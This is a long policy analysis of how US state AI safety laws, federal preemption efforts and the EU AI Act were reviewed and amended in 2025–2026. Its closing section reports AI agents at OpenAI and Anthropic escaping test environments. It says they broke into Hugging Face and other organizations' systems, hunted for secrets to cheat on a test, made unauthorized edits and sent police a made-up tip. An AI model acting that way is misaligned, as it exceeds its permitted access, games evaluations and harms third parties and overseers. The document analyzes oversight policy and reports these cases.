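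The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, also uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and its narrow list of critical safety incidents, which leaves out model thefts that injure nobody. But developers must report these incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must also send this office the same regular summaries of internal-use risks that California requires.

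From January 2028 the office must write a yearly report that combines anonymized information about incidents with "recommended updates to this article, if any". These updates can concern any part of the act, whereas California's Department of Technology reviews only three definitions. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and senior members of both parties on two technology committees. Many reports in California never reach the official register, so it helps that the statute names the recipients, because a minority leader whose copy doesn't arrive has a reason to ask for it.

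New York's office can also make rules. It can't change which companies the law covers, because the thresholds are in the statute, but it may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements". It could perhaps use this power to require reports of near misses, such as a theft that injured nobody. A company might object that the office can't use a regulation to widen a definition set by legislators, or that permission to consider a requirement isn't permission to impose one. If the office does have this power, it can demand better evidence when the existing reports are inadequate, much as NHTSA revised its own crash-reporting order.

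New York has also provided money for analysis. Large developers must share the cost of running the office, and Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million to implement the act. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and other capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. The center could become a source of evidence that doesn't depend on what companies choose to record, but the act doesn't require developers to give it access to their models.

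In May 2026 New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add outside verification of companies' compliance. It was still in committee in the copy published by Smith Moses, a bill tracker. In September, when Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, she said she would look for ways to build on the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The office's first report isn't due until 2028, so if New York tightens the law in 2027, it will probably be acting on these plans.

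### Illinois and its audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. Starting in January 2027, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

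Audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires them. Every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and show the auditor unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

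The audit covers compliance, so a company that faithfully followed a weak safety framework can still get a good report. Legislators will learn from the findings whether companies keep their promises, but only indirectly whether those promises are enough. A serious incident at a company that had just passed its audit would be strong evidence that disclosure alone doesn't work.

Illinois's emergency management agency must send the General Assembly and the governor a yearly report with the same contents as New York's, starting by January 1, 2029. If a developer reported an incident in March 2027, Illinois legislators might first read about it almost two years later, and a bill passed that spring would normally take effect in January 2030. In New York, the same incident could appear in the January 2028 report, and legislators could change the law that year. The Illinois agency or the Attorney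 General may send legislators individual incident reports earlier, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Unlike its New York counterpart, the agency cannot add reporting requirements.

Like California, New York and Illinois may let companies follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York requires companies that do this to send the state copies of their federal reports. Illinois doesn't require copies, but it accepts a federal rule only if the rule includes independent audits.

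None of the yearly reviews is due before 2027, so the table applies the five questions to what the statutes require.

| Question | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When is the review due? | January 1, 2027, then yearly | January 2028, then yearly | January 1, 2029, then yearly |
| Must it use the evidence the law collects? | No. Other agencies summarize the incident and employee reports | The same report must cover incidents, but the recommendations need not rely on them | Same as New York |
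| Can the reviewer change the rule? | No | It can add reporting requirements but can't change the definitions | No |
| Must anyone respond? | No | No | No |
| Has evidence from the law changed it? | Too early: first recommendations due January 2027 | No. The 2026 rewrite came before any reporting | Too early: reporting starts in January 2027 |

New York and Illinois have made it more likely that whoever recommends a change will have read the incident reports. But legislators in all three states can ignore the recommendations without giving a reason.

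States could learn from each other's reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's office is already allowed to share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and these remain exempt from public records requests.

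### Utah's expiring law and its laboratory

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024. It required businesses, if asked, to tell customers that they were dealing with generative AI. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to say so without being asked. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce to run a "learning laboratory". It was due to expire on May 1, 2025.

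Utah's office chooses a subject for the laboratory to study and invites companies and researchers to take part. A company can ask for an agreement that relaxes enforcement for a limited period, for example by giving it time to correct a violation before the state imposes a fine. Each year the office must report the laboratory's findings to a legislative committee and recommend legislation based on them. The office starts with a question that legislators may have to decide, whereas most disclosure laws collect whatever companies happen to report.

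In 2025 Utah legislators extended the act to July 1, 2027, and narrowed its disclosure rules. Businesses now have to disclose their use of AI only when clearly asked, and licensed professionals have to disclose it without being asked only in high-risk situations, such as when the AI gives personal medical advice. This looks like the process Gersen hopes for, in which a deadline makes legislators reconsider a law and improve it. But they voted after only about ten months, too soon for much enforcement or research, and were probably responding mainly to complaints that the rules were too broad.

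The laboratory's work on mental health may be a better example of evidence gathered under one AI law leading to another. The office opened in July 2024 and chose mental health as its first subject. It consulted therapists, companies and researchers, and made an agreement with ElizaChat, a startup developing a chatbot for teenagers. In March 2025 Utah passed HB 452, a law on mental-health chatbots, which took effect that May. Companies must make clear that the chatbot isn't human, may not sell users' health information except in limited circumstances, and may not use what people type to target advertising at them. A company has a legal defense against some claims if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must show, among other things, that licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot and that the company tests it.

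The office has described the law as a product of this work, and the sequence of events is consistent with that. Legislators had ordered the office to recommend legislation, the office studied mental health, and legislators then passed a law on mental health. Representative Jefferson Moss, who sponsored HB 452, had also sponsored the 2024 act in the House.

However, the bill appeared in February 2025, only about seven months after the office opened. No trial could have run longer than that, so the evidence must have come mostly from interviews and existing research. Legislators had other reasons to act. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the case drew national attention. The office was also due to close that spring unless legislators renewed it, so it had a strong incentive to show results.

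Utah might have regulated these chatbots without the laboratory, as other states did, but the laboratory's influence is easier to see in the details of the law. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, while Utah allowed mental-health chatbots under conditions. Utah's law includes a defense for companies that involve therapists and test their products, which reflects the questions the office had been studying. This is probably a case of evidence gathered under an AI law leading to later regulation, which is rare in the United States. But the office sought out that evidence itself. The 2024 act's disclosures went to customers, so they gave the state nothing to analyze.

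HB 286, a 2026 bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have given the Utah office the kind of evidence that California collects. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the office within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

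### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required companies that developed or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most companies using one to assess its impact every year. Companies that discovered a system had discriminated would have had to tell the Attorney General within 90 days. If these duties had applied, Colorado would have collected evidence about AI systems in everyday use, which the frontier laws don't cover.

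Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. Legislators also set up a task force of officials, industry representatives, consumer advocates and other experts, which reported in February 2025. Its report sorted the disputed provisions by how close members were to agreement. Members agreed on a few changes, thought they could settle others with more time, and firmly disagreed about important questions, including the duty of care and whether companies should get a chance to correct violations before the Attorney General could sue.

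A bill to revise the act failed that May. In August Governor Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall. Legislators again failed to agree on a revision and postponed the act to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

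One can see this as learning. The governor had asked for improvements from the start, and legislators left themselves almost two years to make them. The people who would have to comply explained which definitions were unclear and which information they couldn't supply. Correcting such mistakes is cheaper before companies build compliance programs around them. A simpler law that survives in court may also produce more evidence than a demanding one that a judge suspends.

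One can also see it as a retreat. No company had to file a report under the act, so legislators had no evidence of how it worked in practice. The task force collected opinions about the text, many from people with a direct interest in changing it. The 2026 law then removed the testing requirements, which would have been a good source of evidence for a later revision.

The second reading better explains the removal of the testing requirements. The task force had found disagreement over the central duties but no evidence that they would fail, and the lawsuits were filed while legislators were still negotiating. Legislators did learn about the drafting from the process, because companies can judge drafting before a law applies. New York also rewrote its law before it applied, but kept the requirement to report incidents, so its legislators can still find out whether the weaker version is enough.

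### Federal preemption

Congress can override (preempt) state laws. By early December 2026 it had not done so for AI, and attempts to override state AI laws by executive action had not led to a court ruling against any of them.

| Federal step | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium in a budget bill, 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
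| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Tells the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling yet |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Three years of preemption | Not passed |
| Proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, July 2026 | Treats state laws as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme | Still a proposal |
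| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars some new state requirements for AI developers | Its Democratic author is rewriting it |

The June draft would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use. Its July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

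This wording would be especially damaging to the revision loop. If "new" means adopted after the federal law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would remain in force as written. State offices would continue to collect incident reports and recommend changes, but legislators could not adopt any that added to or tightened the requirements. New York's office would probably lose its power to ask for more information.

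As a result of the November elections, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum, so that states could keep or pass stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. President Trump could still veto the bill.

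The case for a single national rule is mainly about cost. At a panel in Washington on December 1, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting rules do the most harm to small companies, which might withdraw from some states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the association's estimate that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

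These arguments are weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the frontier laws put their heaviest duties on the largest companies and New York rewrote its law to match California's. A better argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe would cross state borders, and a federal agency could compare incidents from every developer. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks and states should handle matters such as fraud and children's safety.

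Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test ideas for Congress. He also objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Both value state laws partly for what others can learn from them.

So far, lawmakers have copied each other's texts without waiting for results. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all adopted California's threshold before California had published its first yearly reports. The differences between the states may still be informative. Illinois's law will show what independent audits find, and New York's will show whether companies can produce useful reports within 72 hours. But the same few developers are subject to all three states' laws, so it will be hard to tell which state's rules changed their behavior.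 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Under Trahan's version, someone would also have to decide whether a state's rule is stricter than the federal one. That would be easy if New York added audits to requirements that otherwise matched the federal law. It would be harder if California followed a recommendation to replace the compute threshold with a capability test, which might cover some new developers and exclude others. Companies could then argue that the new definition was weaker in some respects and that federal law therefore overrode it.

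## The EU's first review and first amendment of the AI Act, 2025–2026

The American frontier laws will not produce their first yearly reports until January 2027, but the EU has already completed one review of its AI Act and passed one amendment. In May 2026 the European Commission published its first annual review of the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. In July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the high-risk duties and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The review had found this gap in the bans, but negotiators had already agreed to close it 13 days before the Commission published the review, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had made such images in large numbers.

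### What governments and the public told the Commission

On the most natural reading of Article 112(1), the first annual assessment was due by August 2025. The Commission had gathered its evidence by July 2025 but did not send its report to Parliament and the Council until May 20, 2026. It considers the next assessment due in 2026 as well.

The AI Office first consulted national governments, at four meetings of AI Board subgroups in May and June 2025. According to the European Commission, most governments at the meeting on banned practices saw no need to change the list, and nine said so in writing. Many also saw no need to change the high-risk list.

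They called changes premature, and they had good reasons to wait before judging whether the existing rules worked. The bans had applied for only three months, and no authority could yet enforce them. The high-risk duties had not started, and the Commission had not published its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so governments were still working out what the existing list covered. But a government doesn't need experience of enforcing the bans to notice a harmful practice that none of them covers.

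From June 6 to July 18, 2025, the Commission also consulted the public and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and five from consumer organizations. Slightly more than 10 percent of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20 percent proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the existing bans and high-risk list, so nobody can tell how many of the rest supported them.

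### 3,791 incidents from the news

The Commission looked for evidence of actual harm in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a free database maintained by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Its software collects accounts of harms and near harms from public sources, mostly news media. The Commission took all 3,791 incidents from January 1, 2024, shortly after negotiators settled the AI Act, to May 31, 2025. It sorted them into six categories and examined only the last two closely.

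| Category | Share of incidents | Typical cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the AI Act, or covered well enough by other EU laws | Almost half | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses |
| Probably covered by the rules for AI in regulated products | About 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles |
| Probably covered by the transparency rules | Not given | Deepfakes without a watermark |
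| Hypothetical risks that had not yet caused harm | Not given | None given |
| Possibly a banned practice, or similar to one | About 20% | Face recognition in real time, sexual deepfakes, scams |
| Within one of the eight high-risk areas | About 10% | Software that screens job applicants or flags benefit claimants for fraud |

The last two categories together make up the 30 percent of incidents, roughly 1,100, that the Commission examined in detail. For each one, it asked whether an existing ban or listed use covered the system and, if not, whether the system met the criteria for adding one. Many incidents fell under the existing lists. Some, such as those involving cameras that detect traffic offenses, were less serious than the uses already listed, and others came with too little information to classify.

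In this second step, the Commission describes the groups with phrases such as "a considerable number" instead of figures, because the database holds only short summaries and precise proportions would have been misleading. That is honest, but without baseline figures, readers of the Commission's next assessment won't be able to tell whether scams or political deepfakes have become a larger share of the problem.

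Dropping the hypothetical cases also narrowed what the review could find. The Commission wanted evidence of harm that had happened or was reasonably likely, which is a sensible test for banning something but less suitable for spotting new dangers early.

### Why the evidence came from the press

The Commission used a news database because no incidents had been reported under the Act. The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems did not yet apply, and governments were still appointing the authorities that would receive the reports. The separate duty to report incidents with the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, two months after the period the Commission studied.

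The Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete and unverified, and that many of its incidents happened outside Europe. Journalists' choices about what to cover probably distort it too. A fake nude picture of a public figure makes the news, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored her application. A review that relies on the press should therefore be better at finding visible abuse than unnoticed errors in hiring or lending. This may explain why the clearest gap the Commission found concerned images.

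The review ended with a list of subjects to watch.

| Subject | Who raised it | Why the Commission did not act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Consultation, incidents | Found a "potential regulatory gap" to analyze further |
| Scams and financial fraud | Consultation, incidents | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Political disinformation | Incidents | Other laws cover part of it, and guidelines will clarify the rest |
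| Therapy chatbots and AI companions | One government, consultation | Existing rules cover some of them, and it wants more evidence on the others |
| Emotion recognition in settings such as migration | Consultation | No evidence that the high-risk rules will be inadequate |
| Manipulative and addictive design | Consultation | The worst cases are already illegal |
| Access to housing, utilities and more kinds of insurance | Consultation | Wants data on actual harm |
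| Debt collection by energy, telecom and financial companies | Consultation | Wants to know how widely companies use it and whom it harms |
| More of the systems that run critical infrastructure | Consultation | Same |
| Decisions on licenses, such as for firearms or explosives | One government | Scant evidence of high risk |
| AI that creates malware | One government | Other EU laws seem to cover it |

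Several of these answers result from a lack of evidence, and the Act is poorly designed to supply that evidence. The Commission found that most therapy chatbots outside the medical-device rules match no use on the high-risk list. It promised to collect more evidence on them, "especially once" the high-risk provisions apply. But the makers of unlisted chatbots, like the supplier of the hypothetical disconnection software, will still have no duty to report harm. Unless national authorities look for harm themselves, the next review may again have to rely on newspaper reports.

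The Commission considered whether two existing bans might apply to sexual images made with AI. One bans AI that manipulates people into harmful behavior, and the other bans AI that exploits their age, disability or poverty. Neither covers an app that digitally undresses people in photographs, because the app doesn't induce the victim to do anything. The Commission reported this gap to the legislators but did not propose a law to close it.

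### The Digital Omnibus and the late standards

The Commission had proposed changes to the Act on November 19, 2025, six months before it published the review. In the explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it said slow preparations had made a delay necessary. Governments were late in appointing authorities, and Europe's standards bodies had not finished the harmonized standards, which are technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. Without them, each company would have to work out for itself what requirements such as "human oversight" mean in practice.

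The proposal drew on several consultations. Three in spring 2025 received 718 responses, a later call for evidence received 513, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms received 106. The Commission estimated that its changes would save €297–433 million. It did not prepare a formal impact assessment, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature".

That description fits the simplified forms for smaller companies better than it fits the postponement. The final law postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, so job applicants and benefit claimants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028.

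The postponement was still a response to evidence. Anyone could check that the standards and authorities were late, and the Commission asked those who had to comply about the consequences. But the evidence concerned costs and readiness, and the responses came largely from the organizations that would bear the costs. It could not show how much harm the duties would have prevented, because they had not started. Colorado's legislators had similar evidence when they replaced their AI law before it applied.

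### The trigger clause

The Commission originally proposed a trigger clause instead of a fixed delay. The duties would start after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support to comply. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that this support could take the form of harmonized standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. After the confirmation, the duties would have applied to the listed high-risk uses in six months and to AI in regulated products in 12. Without it, they would have started anyway on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

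The clause could therefore only bring the duties forward from those last dates. If it had become law when the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and the Commission had confirmed readiness that day, the rules would have applied to the listed uses from late January 2027, about ten months earlier than they now will. A confirmation after June 2, 2027, would have made no difference to those uses, because the six months would have ended after the last date.

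A trigger was attractive because the date would have depended on when the standards were ready instead of on another guess. Legislators had set the original date in 2024 by guessing when that would be, and they had guessed wrong. If the standards had arrived early, people would also have been protected sooner.

Companies, however, would not have known their deadline until six months before it. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed dates "essential to provide legal certainty", and Denmark also supported them. *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that governments had moved toward fixed dates by late January. The governments' first compromise removed the Commission's ability to start the duties early. Parliament's committees also thought the trigger would create too much uncertainty,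 according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026).

The condition also required judgment. When Congress tied American limits on ozone-depleting chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, everyone could see whether the parties had voted for a faster timetable. Whether standards and guidelines give companies enough support is much easier to dispute, and companies would have pressed the Commission to say no. The clause would have changed the rule without a new vote in Parliament or the Council, but the change would still have depended on a political decision.

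Legislators set the dates for the high-risk rules at the latest the Commission had proposed. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay proposed, but the public lost the chance of an earlier start. If the standards are late again and not ready by December 2027, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to pass another postponement. Denmark wanted guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they apply. The final text sets 2027 deadlines for some of the Commission's guidance, but asks only that the standards be prepared in a timely way.

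### The Grok images

The November proposal contained no new bans. Around the end of December 2025, a change to Grok, the AI assistant on Musk's social network X, let people generate and share sexualized images of real adults and children, RTÉ later reported. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated at least 6,700 such images between January 5 and 6 alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million in 11 days, according to Eunews. That would be about 270,000 a day, far more than the AI Forensics estimate, so the true number is uncertain.

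The Commission could already act against X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It ordered the company to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, opened a formal investigation and called the images "clearly illegal". This raised the question of whether the AI Act needed its own ban. Slovenia supported one but warned against duplicating existing law. The best argument for a ban is that the Digital Services Act doesn't stop a small company from selling an app designed to undress people, because it deals with how services such as X handle risks and illegal content.

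Sources credit different parties with the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, attributes it to the Council, which included it in its negotiating position in March 2026, and notes that Parliament adopted an equivalent at about the same time. The Government of Spain's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) traces it to a Spanish proposal in January, with French support. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) quotes a member who, after the final vote, was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". The sequence of events supports part of each account.

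| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | Spain makes its proposal |
| January 15 | 57 members of Parliament, from the center-right to the far left, ask the Commission for a ban |
| February 11 | A Council document includes Spanish and French drafts of a ban |
| February 13 | The Council presidency's second compromise still lacks one |
| March 13 | The Council adopts a negotiating position with a ban |
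| March 18 | Two parliamentary committees approve a position with a ban |
| March 26 | The full Parliament adopts that position by 569 votes to 45 |
| May 7 | Negotiators agree on the final text |
| May 20 | The Commission publishes its first annual review |
| July 27 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| December 2 | The ban starts to apply |

The members' January appeal is the earliest demand with a precise date. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports it and also mentions the Commission's annual review duty. The members asked the Commission to act but did not draft an amendment. Parliament's lead negotiators left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The earliest known drafts of the new provision are the Spanish and French texts of February, described in Agence Europe's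 *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. Spain and France therefore have the strongest claim to have put the ban into the Omnibus, and the Council was the first institution to adopt it formally.

The ban may have passed in 2026 only because the Omnibus was already under negotiation. Legislators had to finish the Omnibus before August 2, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have started. Finland opposed adding new bans because it feared missing that date, and Belgium supported the Spanish proposal only if it caused no delay. The Omnibus took effect six days before the deadline. The American drug-safety reforms of 2007 passed in much the same way, after a scandal had created demand for them and Congress could add them to a bill renewing an expiring fee law.

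### Whether the review contributed

The review probably did not cause the ban. The Commission published it after negotiators had agreed on the text, and parts of it were already out of date. A footnote still describes the start date of the high-risk duties as under negotiation, and the conclusion treats the gap on sexual images as needing further analysis. Commission officials took part in the negotiations and may have shared their findings informally. The Commission also seemed open to a ban before the Council adopted one, so some influence is possible, but no published document shows it.

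The preamble to the new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does refer to the EU's duty under Article 112(1) to keep the list of bans under review. It justifies the amendment by citing "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of AI systems that make such images. It doesn't cite the Commission's report or its 3,791 incidents. Legislators used the review clause to explain why they were reopening the list, but their evidence came from widely known events since the Act's adoption.

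Yet the Commission's method had worked, at least on this subject. The incidents it covered ended in May 2025, seven months before the Grok images, and already included enough sexual deepfakes to expose the gap. If the Commission had finished the review by August 2025, it could have put a ban in its November proposal. Governments had access to the same news coverage in spring 2025, when most saw no reason to change the list. The Grok scandal showed them the scale of the abuse and made waiting politically damaging, but it gave them little new information about whether such tools were possible.

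### What the ban covers

The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

A company may not sell or offer an AI system intended to make such material. If the system has another purpose, the company breaks the law only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the law only if they use a system to make the material. A general image generator that occasionally produces a nude despite good filters would probably be legal. One with weak filters, whose users had found an easy way to undress people in photographs, would probably be illegal unless its developer quickly corrected the problem.

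Which precautions count as "reasonable" will depend on the state of the art, so the standard can rise without an amendment as filters improve. National authorities and courts will have to decide what the standard requires at any given time. For the next review, the Commission should be able to use the authorities' yearly reports on banned practices, which would be its first regular evidence from the Act's enforcement.

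### Consequences for the next reviews

The Omnibus did not amend Article 112, so the review dates stay the same. However, the duties for AI in regulated products will now start on August 2, 2028, the day the first large set of reports is due. The Commission could still add a use to the high-risk list before December 2027, but suppliers of AI for that use would have no high-risk duties until then.

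The end date of the annual assessments is also less certain because the Omnibus added two new powers to Article 97 with their own five-year period, which started in July 2026. The assessments most naturally follow the original period, which covers the power to change the high-risk list, but the text no longer gives a single end date.

Parliament and the Council also kept, in a simpler form, a registration requirement that the Commission had wanted to drop. A company can declare that a system used in a high-risk area is not high-risk if the system performs only a minor task, but it must still register the system in a public EU database. Without this requirement, authorities would have struggled to find out how many companies were using the exemption, let alone whether they were abusing it.

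They accepted the Commission's plan on monitoring. The Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission was supposed to set a standard template for their monitoring plans. It will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. This lets companies adapt their plans to their own products, but it may make it harder for authorities to compare results across companies.

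The AI Office's new role could help later reviews more than either of these changes. Under the amended Act, it supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order companies to keep documents and demand access to their systems. If something like the Grok scandal happened on X again, the office that prepares the annual assessment could investigate it directly, without having to rely on press reports.

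The Omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt, by August 2, 2027, delegated acts that identify where the Act's high-risk duties overlap with product-safety laws, so that companies can skip the duplicated parts without lowering protection. The Commission has no such deadline for using its delegated powers to add a high-risk use or update the compute threshold.

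## California's first year of evidence, 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first yearly reports under it are due on January 1, 2027. The California government acted before any arrived. In July the public learned that AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organizations' computers. In September Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI and ordered a review of the state's safety rules. In November his administration proposed minimum safety standards, mandatory outside testing and a power to shut down dangerous models.

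### The scheduled reports

By early December 2026 none of the three yearly reports had appeared, though none was late. The California Department of Technology said it would review only comments on the law's definitions that arrived before June 1, and that it might publish them with the senders' names. No comments appear to have been published, so outsiders can't tell what companies or researchers asked for. The deadline was about six weeks before the first hack became public, so the comments could not have cited it. The department may still consider later events on its own.

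An August 7 copy of the register kept by the California Office of Legislative Counsel showed no filing from the Department of Technology. Another entry, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, was also blank. It covers a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud service meant to widen access to AI. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the department, must write the plan, due the same day as the department's filing.

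Developers report incidents to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of the Office of Emergency Services. The state has not published how many reports it has received, and journalists can't count them because they are exempt from public records requests. The first figure may come with the yearly summary. A low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little went wrong or that the law's definition of an incident left out most problems.

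### The Hugging Face attack

The best-known incident came to light because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers, and its chief executive called the intrusion "an attack unlike anything we've seen before" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). According to OpenAI's August report on the incident and Fortune's coverage, the attack took place on July 11–13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

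OpenAI had been testing the agents with reduced safeguards because it believed the agents were isolated. They found a way onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law requires companies to report incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in theft or damage. The agents broke into another company's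 servers, but nobody was hurt.

The July 2025 draft, which also counted property damage, might have made the break-in reportable. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047.

### How each incident became known

If the evidence for revising SB 53 had come from the law itself, at least some of the year's incidents should have come to light through reports made under it.

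| Incident | What happened | Who made it known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI agents broke into the company's servers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three outside organizations | Anthropic's Claude models left their test environments and broke in | Anthropic |
| Six more cases at OpenAI | "Unexpected or concerning" behavior | OpenAI |
| Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites | OpenAI agents interacted with the sites in unexpected ways | OpenAI, after an internal review |
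| Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia | OpenAI agents made unauthorized edits and sent millions of automated requests | Wikimedia |
| Philadelphia police | An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder | Anthropic, which told the police |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files | OpenAI, which told the Australian government |

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions Anthropic's disclosure of the three break-ins. CBS News describes two more disclosures, which may overlap, in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* and *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The last three rows come from a newsletter, AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a weaker source.

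In every case, the victim or the developer disclosed the incident. Developers chose when to disclose, and some were slow. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. Wikimedia thinks the automated requests may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata database in May, but the public didn't hear about the requests until several months later.

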